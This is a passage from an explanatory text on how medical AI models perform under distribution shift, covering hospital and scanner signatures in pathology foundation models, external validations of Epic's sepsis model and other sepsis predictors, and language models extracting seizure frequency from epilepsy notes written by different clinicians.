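Here i runs over all tiles and j over the k neighbours of tile i, y is the class, c is the centre, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. An index above 1 means that neighbours share a class more often than they share a centre.

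Suppose a tile shows breast cancer and comes from hospital A, and its ten nearest neighbours are as follows.

| | From hospital A | From other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5 | 1 |
| Other cancers | 3 | 1 |

Six neighbours share the tile's class and eight share its hospital, so this tile alone would give an index of 6/8, or 0.75.

De Jong and colleagues applied the index to ten foundation models, using 2,000 tiles of five cancers from five centres. Virchow2 scored 1.2, and the other nine scored below 1. Virchow and UNI2-h both scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. All ten models strongly encoded the medical centre. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's features identified the centre correctly for 99.3% of tiles, but the cancer type for only 83%.

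The researchers also examined whether the centre's signature contributed to wrong answers. They classified each tile by a vote of its nearest neighbours. When the vote was wrong, they checked what share of the neighbours that had voted for the wrong cancer came from the tile's own centre. They limited this analysis to breast and colon cancer, the two cancers with tiles from all five centres, so the share expected by chance was one in five. The share was higher in every model. In Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the tile's own centre more than 95% of the time. The models therefore tended to confuse a tile with tiles of another cancer from the same centre.

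### PathoROB: 20 models and 34 centres

De Jong then joined Kömen and colleagues to build a larger benchmark, PathoROB (2025), with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of them work, all 20 foundation models they tested had robustness deficits, and the hospital could be predicted from the models' features with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue and labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal with high confidence.

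PathoROB changed the formula. A neighbour that shares both the class and the hospital says little about which of them brought the two tiles together, and the same is true of a neighbour that shares neither. The new index ignores both. It counts only neighbours of the same class from another hospital (SO) and neighbours of another class from the same hospital (OS):

Robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

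In the example above, SO is 1 and OS is 3, so the new index is 0.25. It runs from 0 to 1, and its values aren't comparable to those of the 2025 original, where 1 marked balance.

Ebbert and Della Corte report that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that robustness correlated with the size of the training set (0.692). This suggests that more data help, but larger training sets usually also cover more laboratories and tend to be used for larger models. Size alone isn't enough, since de Jong and colleagues found Phikon-v2 less robust than Phikon, even though Phikon-v2 learned from 460 million tiles and Phikon from 40 million.

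### Finetuning against the laboratory's signature

In July 2026, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues reported in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that further training can remove much of the signature. They finetuned ten foundation models, and the average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The index rose for every model, though by very different amounts.

| Model | Average index before | Average index after | CAMELYON before | CAMELYON after |
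|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.799 | 0.935 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 | 0.382 | 0.872 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 0.011 | 0.244 |

The CAMELYON columns are the most informative because the finetuning data included none of its five hospitals, so the models had not just learned to ignore the signatures of hospitals they were finetuned on.

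Results from Phikon-v2 also suggest that the signature comes from the scanner. Before finetuning, the model's embeddings of tiles from the three Dutch hospitals that used the same 3DHistech scanner formed one cluster, while the other two hospitals, each with a different scanner, formed separate clusters. After finetuning, the hospitals mixed and tumour separated from normal tissue. WILDS, however, cites earlier work in which staining was the main source of variation. Five hospitals are too few to settle the question, and the answer may differ between models.

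Performance on other tasks mostly improved too. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations or survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. These scores matter because a model could become robust by discarding information, including information about disease.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) was written by four employees of Waiv, a company that makes pathology foundation models, and one of the ten models is Waiv's own. Waiv released two of the finetuned models, so others can test those. But the paper had no method section as of September 2026, so nobody else could repeat the finetuning.

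This later paper, from November, describes an open training method. It uses PLISM, a public dataset of 46 types of human tissue that its creators stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. In each training step, the model receives tiles from 900 places in the tissue under two combinations of stain and scanner. It has to match each tile under one combination to the tile from the same place under the other. All 900 candidates share one stain and scanner, so the model can identify the right one only by its tissue. The method needs no diagnoses and trains small added components with less than 5% as many parameters as the model itself.

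The index rose in all seven models tested, to between 0.84 and 0.91. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. They did not use AUROC for this, and it rose by an average of 0.009 to 0.038 across 38 slide-level tasks. However, calibration worsened in four of the seven models. Scores on one set of cancer tiles also fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. The models may have lost a shortcut that used to help them on those tiles, or real information about the tissue, and the experiments can't distinguish the two.

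### From the index to diagnoses

A model with a low index can still be good at finding cancer. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 pathology models on CAMELYON tiles. The index ranged from 0.009 to 0.842, but a vote of nearest neighbours distinguished tumour from normal tissue with an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99 in every model. Hibou-L had an index of 0.013 and an accuracy of 0.97. This can happen because most of a tile's nearest neighbours share both its class and its hospital, and these neighbours help the vote but don't count towards the index.

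A high index doesn't mean that a model is useful either. DINOv2-B, which was trained on natural images, had a higher index than 12 of the 20 pathology models but the lowest tumour accuracy of all. Ebbert and Della Corte found something similar in prostate cancer, where Virchow2, the most robust model in de Jong and colleagues' test, tied for the lowest accuracy on unseen slides. HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy, even though its features were the best at identifying the individual slide. With only nine slides, this result is a reason for caution but not strong evidence.

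The index is a better guide to what happens when the training data contain a shortcut. Grisi and colleagues used a PathoROB experiment that resembles the engineered X-ray cohorts. They trained classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly linked, and measured how much performance fell. Models with a higher index lost less performance, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 across three datasets. Developers can therefore use the index to identify this risk before they train a classifier.

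Grisi and colleagues also criticise how the index is calculated. On CAMELYON it considers only the 11 nearest neighbours, and in many cases none of them is of a kind that counts. Depending on the model, only 10 to 46% of tiles contribute to the score, so two models' scores can describe different sets of tiles. They propose a measure that gives every tile a value:

Margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

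Here d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest tiles of the same class from other hospitals, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest tiles of other classes from the same hospital. A negative margin means that the hospital influences the tile's position more than the biology does. The margin was zero or less for 99% of CAMELYON tiles in Hibou-L, and for 13% even in Virchow2, which had the joint highest median.

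This measure ranks the models much as the index does. It predicts the loss from a shortcut less well at hospitals outside the training data (correlations of 0.64 to 0.85) than at the training hospitals (0.88 to 0.93). Besides a different signature, a new hospital can have different patients and different disease, which neither measure accounts for. Filiot and colleagues call the index a proxy that doesn't directly measure how well a model performs a specific task under shift. A hospital would still have to test the finished classifier on its own slides.

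Companies also use the index to promote their models. Aignostics, which helped build PathoROB, reports in *Atlas 2* (2026) that its own models are the most robust. In Filiot and colleagues' ranking, Atlas 2 comes first with 0.928 and Waiv's finetuned Midnight-12k second with 0.924, a difference too small to justify preferring one for diagnosis.

### Every class from every hospital, and one slide on several scanners

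All these results depend on how researchers collected or selected the slides. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), one of the largest public collections, contains tissue from more than 140 institutions, but each of its site codes stands for one institution and one cancer type. A model that can identify a slide's source can therefore often predict the cancer type. Adding more institutions doesn't help if each contributes different diseases.

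The remedy is to collect every class from every hospital, ideally in equal numbers, so that the hospital gives no information about the class. De Jong and colleagues came close, with tiles for 20 of the 25 combinations of cancer and centre. One of PathoROB's datasets has 94 groups from TCGA, each with two cancers that both came from the same two centres. With such data, researchers can tell whether tiles lie together because of the disease or because of the hospital, which they couldn't do if every cancer came from a different hospital. But balanced data can't show what PPV a hospital should expect at its own prevalence.

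SCORPION, another public dataset, isolates the effect of the scanner. It contains 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines. The patient, section and stain are the same in all five images, so any difference in a model's output must come from the scanning. The November finetuning paper cites a study with this design, in which calibration shifted between scanners even though AUROC stayed largely stable. A patient's score could therefore cross a treatment threshold because of the scanner alone. In the same study, neither model size nor the amount of training data reliably predicted robustness, so the correlation found with PathoROB may not hold when only the scanner changes.

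Such collections can be small and still be useful for training. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports tests of seven models on soft-tissue tumour slides with controlled changes in staining and scanning. The foundation models performed fairly well despite the changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. Laboratories can also simulate some of the variation on a computer. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) simulate staining conditions with known, measurable properties, so they can trace a change in performance to a particular property of the stain.

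Rescanning a slide can't show the effects of anything done before scanning. The stain comparisons in PLISM had to use neighbouring sections of tissue, which don't contain exactly the same cells, so a model trained to treat them as identical may learn to ignore small but real differences. PLISM also comes entirely from one institution, and differences in how hospitals fix and process tissue appear only in slides those hospitals prepared themselves.

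## The Epic sepsis model across American hospitals

The pneumonia detectors and most of the pathology models were research tools, but the Epic sepsis model was already alerting staff at hundreds of American hospitals when independent researchers found that it missed most sepsis cases at one of them.

Epic Systems makes software that many hospitals use for patient records. It had about 41% of the American inpatient market in 2025, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). In 2018 the company released a model that estimates which hospital patients will develop sepsis. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour of delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality.

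The software scores every patient from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, using data such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of sepsis. When the score reaches the hospital's threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alert and decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment. One patient can trigger many alerts in a day, so hospitals often silence further alerts for some hours after the first.

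Version 1 of the model was a penalised logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Epic set the weights using 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 and used the same weights at every hospital. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The model came with software that hospitals already used, so they could adopt it without training data of their own. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) quotes a Wired article saying that outsiders knew little about the model at that point because nobody had independently validated it. Karandeep Singh, who later worked on an independent validation, argued that Epic's models need more scrutiny than others because Epic also controls the platform on which competing models run.

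### Version 1 at Michigan and at nine other hospitals

In 2021, Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested version 1 of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their hospital. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (PPV). Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients.

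Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before use. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have caught fewer than 33% of the sepsis patients. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is about 7% of the patients with sepsis. Since the model flagged roughly 6,900 hospitalisations, staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183.

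The model might have performed worse at Michigan than at most hospitals. In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues reported on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues later obtained the results for each hospital, shown here from the lowest rate of sepsis to the highest.

| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
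| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The model was little better than chance at hospitals A and B, which had the most sepsis. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds that it also did worse where more patients had several illnesses or cancer. AUROC doesn't directly depend on prevalence, so a high rate of sepsis probably indicates that a hospital has sicker patients, whose other illnesses produce many of the same symptoms and test results. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. Hospital H was an exception to the pattern, with less sepsis than hospital E but a much lower AUROC, and nine hospitals are too few to separate the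 effects of traits that tend to occur together.

Patel and colleagues pooled these nine results with two from Michigan and got an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The heterogeneity, the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain, was 99.7%. With tens of thousands of encounters per hospital, chance explains almost none of the variation, so this figure would be high even if the hospitals differed only modestly. The range from 0.54 to 0.72 better shows how much they differed. The average mostly reflects one network, which supplied 87% of the encounters, but none of the 11 results reached even the bottom of Epic's range.

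Some of Epic's other models came closer to the company's figures. The deterioration index, which predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care or death, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests, but its individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

### Why version 1 scored lower than Epic reported

Part of the gap arises because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, not because the hospital changed. Epic used billing codes, and the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that billing codes alone are an imprecise definition and not the one that matters to patients. At a hospital where investigators also used diagnosis codes, version 1 of the model had an AUROC of 0.834, slightly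 above Epic's range.

Dutta and colleagues' comparison of three definitions gives an idea of how much this can matter. They scored version 2 of the model at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system based in Boston.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
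| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The AUROC differed by as much as 0.09. One likely reason is that under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, half of the patients already had sepsis 1.7 hours after they arrived, so the model had few measurements to work with. The definitions ranked differently by PPV than by AUROC. At thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alarms, PPV was 11.4% for Sepsis-3 and 6.8% for SEP-1, because fewer patients met the SEP-1 definition.

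Timing affects measured accuracy even more when researchers count scores from after clinicians have acted. Billing codes record that a patient had sepsis but not the hour it began. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes a later test of version 1 on 77,000 adults. The AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

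All three calculations used the same hospital, patients and model, so none of this difference is distribution shift. The fall from 0.87 to 0.62 is larger than the gap between Epic's range and the 0.63 at Michigan, so the choice of which scores to count could explain most or even all of that gap.

The inputs made this problem worse. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely reasons for version 1's poor results. When a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the doctor then gets an alert about something they already suspected. What an antibiotic order indicates also depends on local prescribing habits, as with donepezil in the dementia example.

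*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that version 1 gave little warning of sepsis in 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in Texas. The model raised an alert at some point in 41% of the encounters with sepsis, but within a six-hour window its sensitivity was 14.7% and its PPV was 7.6%. The median lead time was zero minutes, so at least half of the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis.

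Measurement choices explain less of the variation among Lyons and colleagues' nine hospitals, which were all part of one study. The most likely explanation there is case mix, because sepsis is harder to recognise in some patients than in others, even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services of a single hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables were associated with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Standard signs such as creatinine and the white cell count failed to separate patients with and without sepsis in some services, and only lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen, was associated with sepsis in all nine. These percentages count statistically significant results, which are easier to get in a service with more patients, so they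 may exaggerate the contrast. But Dutta and colleagues found the same order when they predicted sepsis within eight hours, with an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

Version 1's age may also have hurt its performance. Its training data ended in 2015, before the Sepsis-3 definition existed, and Lyons and colleagues' data came from the COVID-19 pandemic. How much this contributed is unclear. All of these hospitals were new sites for the model and tested it on data from a later period, so the tests can't separate the effects of site and time.

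### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. Epic selected its 66 inputs from 900 candidates, and its training labels follow Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used version 1.

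Hospitals can also finetune version 2. Epic fixes the model's design, inputs and training settings. The hospital matches each input to an item in its own records and trains the model on data from its past patients. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends training on at least 35,000 encounters. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 from the first five months of 2023.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had finetuned it. Wong and a co-author, Singh, had both worked on the critical 2021 study. The researchers collected scores as the model produced them in routine use and set the threshold at each site to give 60% sensitivity.

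| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis among those analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 0.07 to 0.14. Version 2 was better at every site and threshold. This comparison is much more reliable than one between studies, because both versions were tested on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis.

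The AUROC of 0.92 at MetroHealth, a large public hospital in Cleveland, isn't directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, because the earlier study covered only patients admitted to hospital, while this one also included people who went home from the emergency department. At MetroHealth and Emory, the median stay was about five hours. Healthy people are easy to rank below patients with sepsis, so including them raises the AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Differences in the share of short visits probably also explain some of the variation between the four systems. Wong and colleagues also point to the timing of sepsis. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, and sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is harder to predict.

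The model had a higher AUROC at MetroHealth than at Oregon but a lower PPV, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth and PPV falls as prevalence falls.

The thresholds are the clearest reason for a hospital to be wary of copying another's settings. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, while Emory reached the same sensitivity with a threshold of 37, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, which would have given a sensitivity below 60% at Michigan and above 60% at the other three sites. Each site had finetuned its own copy of the model, so there is no reason to expect the same score to mean the same risk everywhere.

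Even the 60% sensitivity at Michigan overstates the model's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, because such scores are unreliable. Patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour therefore had no usable score, and the study left them out. They made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If these patients count as missed, sensitivity at Michigan falls to about 42%. The share of cases left out this way depends on how quickly a hospital draws and analyses blood, not on how well the model was trained.

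The PPVs in the table count each hospital stay once, but staff respond to individual alerts. When the researchers checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours of each score above the threshold, PPV was 3 to 5%, so staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. Silencing alerts for eight hours reduced their number but did not make them more accurate.

Version 2 seems to depend less on what clinicians already suspect. When Wong and colleagues required a score to come before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, but did not change when they kept only those from before blood cultures or antibiotics. The two teams handled the timing differently, so it remains somewhat uncertain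 how much the model adds to a doctor's own suspicion.

Alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is, because Sepsis-3 counts a patient as possibly infected when a doctor has ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. The effect was probably small, since Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after version 2 went live, and version 1 had already been sending alerts. At Mass General Brigham, where staff couldn't see the scores, the AUROC was 0.89, within the range of the four systems.

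### How much local finetuning contributed

Local finetuning may not explain the improvement, because the type of model, the inputs and the outcome in the training data all changed at the same time. The change of outcome also affects the comparison, because Wong and colleagues judged both versions by Sepsis-3, which only version 2 was trained to predict. All four health systems finetuned version 2 before using it, so their results can't show how it would have performed without finetuning.

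*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 without local finetuning on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals, where the model ran silently. With each hospitalisation counted once, the AUROC was 0.86, about the middle of the range for the four finetuned systems. At a threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62% and PPV was 14.5%. The AUROC suggests that the new base model accounts for much of the improvement, although the finetuned systems were tested at different hospitals with different patients.

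Individual predictions were much less accurate. Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the finetuned model at Mass General Brigham with the same eight-hour window. PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one. When they silenced alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Under this rule, a false alert soon after admission can block a useful one a few hours later.

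Finetuning may help a model judge when sepsis will start, or the results may differ because the methods did. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them. If the other researchers pooled the scores from all hours, as is common, part of their model's AUROC came from ranking new arrivals above patients who had been in hospital for days. That ranking requires little information about the individual patient, and it is usually right because 72% of the sepsis cases in Tuttle and colleagues' data began within 12 hours of admission. The pooled X-ray test had the same weakness.

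A hospital could isolate the effect of finetuning by running the base model and its own finetuned copy silently on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis and the same way of counting.

Epic responded to the 2026 meta-analysis by pointing to version 2 of its sepsis model. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson said that most of the studies concerned first-generation models, that the current sepsis model has built-in localisation to deal with differences between sites, and that its validation at four health systems was independent. Epic also said it already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally. The point about older models is fair, since all 11 sepsis results in the meta-analysis came from version 1, but more than 100 organisations were still using that version in 2025. The four-system validation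 of version 2 also found a low PPV and large differences between sites, even though every site had used the localisation.

### A Duke model in Ohio and a Boston model in Berlin

Other sepsis models have performed both better and worse at new sites. Duke University in North Carolina developed Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model for emergency departments. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) reports internal and temporal tests of Duke's model at Duke. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) reports an external test on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across Summa's four emergency departments.

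This strong result shows that a model developed at a university hospital can rank patients well at a community system. It doesn't show that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's model. The test included only emergency patients and only the first 36 hours of each encounter, conditions under which Epic's version 2 also did best. Several of the study's authors had written software licensed to Cohere Med, a company whose employees took part in the study. The test was also retrospective, so it can't show what happens once staff act on the alerts. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of the model's use at Duke, warns that an alert may prompt treatment for a patient who then never develops sepsis. If the treatment prevented the sepsis, the records will still count the alert as false, and a model retrained on them will learn to underestimate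 the risk for similar patients.

Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues had much less success moving a sepsis model from Boston to Berlin (*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, 2026). Their neural network estimated every hour the risk that an intensive-care patient would develop sepsis within six hours. They trained it on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital, and applied it unchanged to 40,132 stays in eight intensive-care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The AUROC was 0.84 on held-out Boston patients and 0.67 in Berlin.

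Some of this loss again depends on how the researchers counted. Patients without sepsis are usually stable in the hours before they leave intensive care, which makes those hours easy for a model to classify. When the researchers cut off these patients' records at a point comparable to when sepsis began in other patients, the AUROC fell by 0.06 in Boston but hardly changed in Berlin, so the gap between the two shrank from 0.17 to 0.11.

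The labels differed as well. The Berlin data contained no microbiology results, so the researchers inferred a suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics. Every Berlin patient with sepsis had therefore received such a course, compared with 74% in Boston. In Berlin, 43% of patients received drugs to raise their blood pressure, compared with 13% in Boston, so treatment also differed or the Berlin patients were sicker. Distance alone is a poor explanation for the drop in performance, because in the team's earlier work, models trained on the Boston data had lost 0.07 and 0.09 on two other European datasets and 0.10 on another American one.

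To catch 80% of the sepsis, the model would have raised an alarm for each patient without sepsis about once every two hours in Berlin and once every four hours in Boston. Do and colleagues also checked how well the model could predict sepsis up to 100 hours ahead, which is far too early for an alarm to be useful. Its performance fell towards chance in Berlin, as expected, but stayed higher in Boston, possibly because the model had learned patterns in the hospital's records that were not signs of approaching sepsis.

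## Epilepsy notes written by specialists and by other clinicians

A model's performance can change within a single hospital when the notes come from a different care team. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania measured this with clinic notes on epilepsy patients. Their language models read notes by epilepsy specialists nearly as well as people did, but made many more mistakes on notes by other clinicians in the same health system.

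### Three questions about each note

One of the main measures of whether epilepsy treatment works is whether patients still have seizures, and how often. Much of this information exists only as free text, which takes people a long time to read. In *Extracting seizure frequency from epilepsy clinic notes*, Xie, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) trained models to find it.

The models answered three questions about each note. The first was whether the patient had had a seizure in the past year or since the last visit, whichever period was shorter. The models chose between "seizure-free", "having seizures" and "unclear". The other two questions were how often the patient had seizures and when the last one was. For these, the models copied out the relevant words from the note, such as "3 seizures in the last 6 months" or "last seizure was in 2015". If the note didn't contain the answer, the models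 were supposed to return nothing.

The researchers started with BERT and two related models, which are small by today's standards. They trained the models to fill in hidden words in 78,000 unlabelled Penn notes, then on public question-answering data, and then on 700 notes labelled by people. On another 300 labelled notes, the best model's median accuracy at judging whether patients were seizure-free was 84%, compared with 92% for the human annotators. The models did about as well as people at copying out the right text. However, the same eight epilepsy specialists had written all 1,000 labelled notes, so this internal test couldn't show how well the models would read notes by anyone else.

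### Results by author

In *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023) ran the finished models on 100 notes by neurologists who don't specialise in epilepsy and 100 notes by clinicians outside neurology. All 200 notes contained the word "seizure". Two of the researchers labelled them by the same rules as before.

| | Epilepsy specialists | Other neurologists | Non-neurologists |
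|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure-free | 30% | 33% | 30% |
| Having seizures | 62% | 47% | 35% |
| Unclear | 8% | 20% | 35% |
| Note states seizure frequency | 36% | 14% | 7% |
| Note states date of last seizure | 50% | 48% | 36% |

The models' agreement with human labels of seizure freedom was 0.17 lower on notes by other neurologists than on notes by epilepsy specialists, and a further 0.12 lower on notes by non-neurologists. The notes were only slightly harder for people to label, as chance-corrected agreement between annotators was 0.82 on notes by both groups of neurologists and 0.74 on notes by non-neurologists.

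Some of the loss probably comes from the larger share of unclear notes. Few of the training notes were unclear, so a model trained on them may seldom answer "unclear". If it got every unclear note wrong and was as accurate as before on the rest, its accuracy would fall from 84% to 73% on other neurologists' notes and to 59% on non-neurologists' notes. The measured drops correspond to accuracies of about 67% and 55%, so this difference could explain much of the loss but probably not all of it.

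### Why the score for seizure frequency rose

The researchers scored the copied text by F1, which measures its overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). For the date of the last seizure, F1 was 0.07 lower on other neurologists' notes than on specialists' notes, and 0.09 lower on non-neurologists' notes. For seizure frequency, F1 was 0.12 higher on non-neurologists' notes than on specialists'.

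The models had not become better at finding seizure frequencies. A model gets full marks for returning nothing when a note has no answer, and 93% of the non-neurologists' notes didn't state a frequency. If p is the share of notes that contain an answer, then:

Overall F1 = p × (F1 on notes with an answer) + (1 − p) × (F1 on notes without one)

Suppose a model scores 0.95 on notes that don't state a seizure frequency, whoever wrote them. On notes that do, it scores 0.70 if a specialist wrote them and 0.50 if a non-neurologist did. Since 36% of the specialists' notes and 7% of the non-neurologists' notes state a frequency, the model's overall score is 0.36 × 0.70 + 0.64 × 0.95 = 0.86 for specialists and 0.07 × 0.50 + 0.93 × 0.95 = 0.92 for non-neurologists. The overall score is higher for non-neurologists even though the model is much worse at extracting the frequency from their notes. A model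 that answered "no frequency stated" for every note would score 0.64 on the specialists' notes and 0.93 on the non-neurologists'.

When Xie and colleagues separated notes that contained an answer from notes that didn't, the apparent improvement disappeared. The models did equally well for all three groups of clinicians on notes without an answer, but on notes with one, F1 was at least 0.11 lower for both groups of non-specialists than for specialists. The researchers combined frequency and date here, which was sensible because only seven of the non-neurologists' notes stated a frequency. A test set of 100 notes can therefore be far too small if few of them state the fact of interest.

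As with the pneumonia detector's pooled AUROC of 0.931, the overall score depended heavily on the mix of cases.

### The key sentence and the text around it

Xie and colleagues suspected that the loss came from differences in both the wording of the sentence that contains the answer and the text around it. A specialist names the type of seizure and adds that there was no convulsion, while another doctor may write only that the patient had a seizure on Sunday. A specialist's note is also mostly about epilepsy, while a cardiologist's may mention a seizure briefly and then discuss the heart.

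The researchers used two measures of similarity to compare each test note with the 700 training notes, treating the key sentence and the surrounding text separately. Levenshtein similarity is based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, so it reflects wording. Cosine similarity reflects meaning, because it compares features that a neural network computes from each text, much as pathology models compute features from tiles.

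The models did better on notes that resembled the training notes. Their performance was more closely linked to similarity in the surrounding text when they judged whether a patient was seizure-free, and to similarity in the key sentence when they copied out an answer. This is plausible, since a model may need the whole passage to judge seizure freedom but only has to recognise a phrase to copy it. Notes from the different groups of clinicians differed most consistently in the meaning of the surrounding text, which was furthest from the training notes when a non-neurologist had written it.

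These are only associations. Non-neurologists' notes differed from the training notes in wording, topic and mix of answers, and the analysis can't show how much each difference contributed.

### Epilepsy specialists at another hospital

The researchers also tested the models at a different hospital within the same specialty, using 100 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan. Michigan's notes were laid out differently, and some lacked the headings that the Penn software used to find the patient's recent history. The researchers didn't retrain the models, but they changed the software to look for phrases such as "interval history" and take the 1,506 characters starting there.

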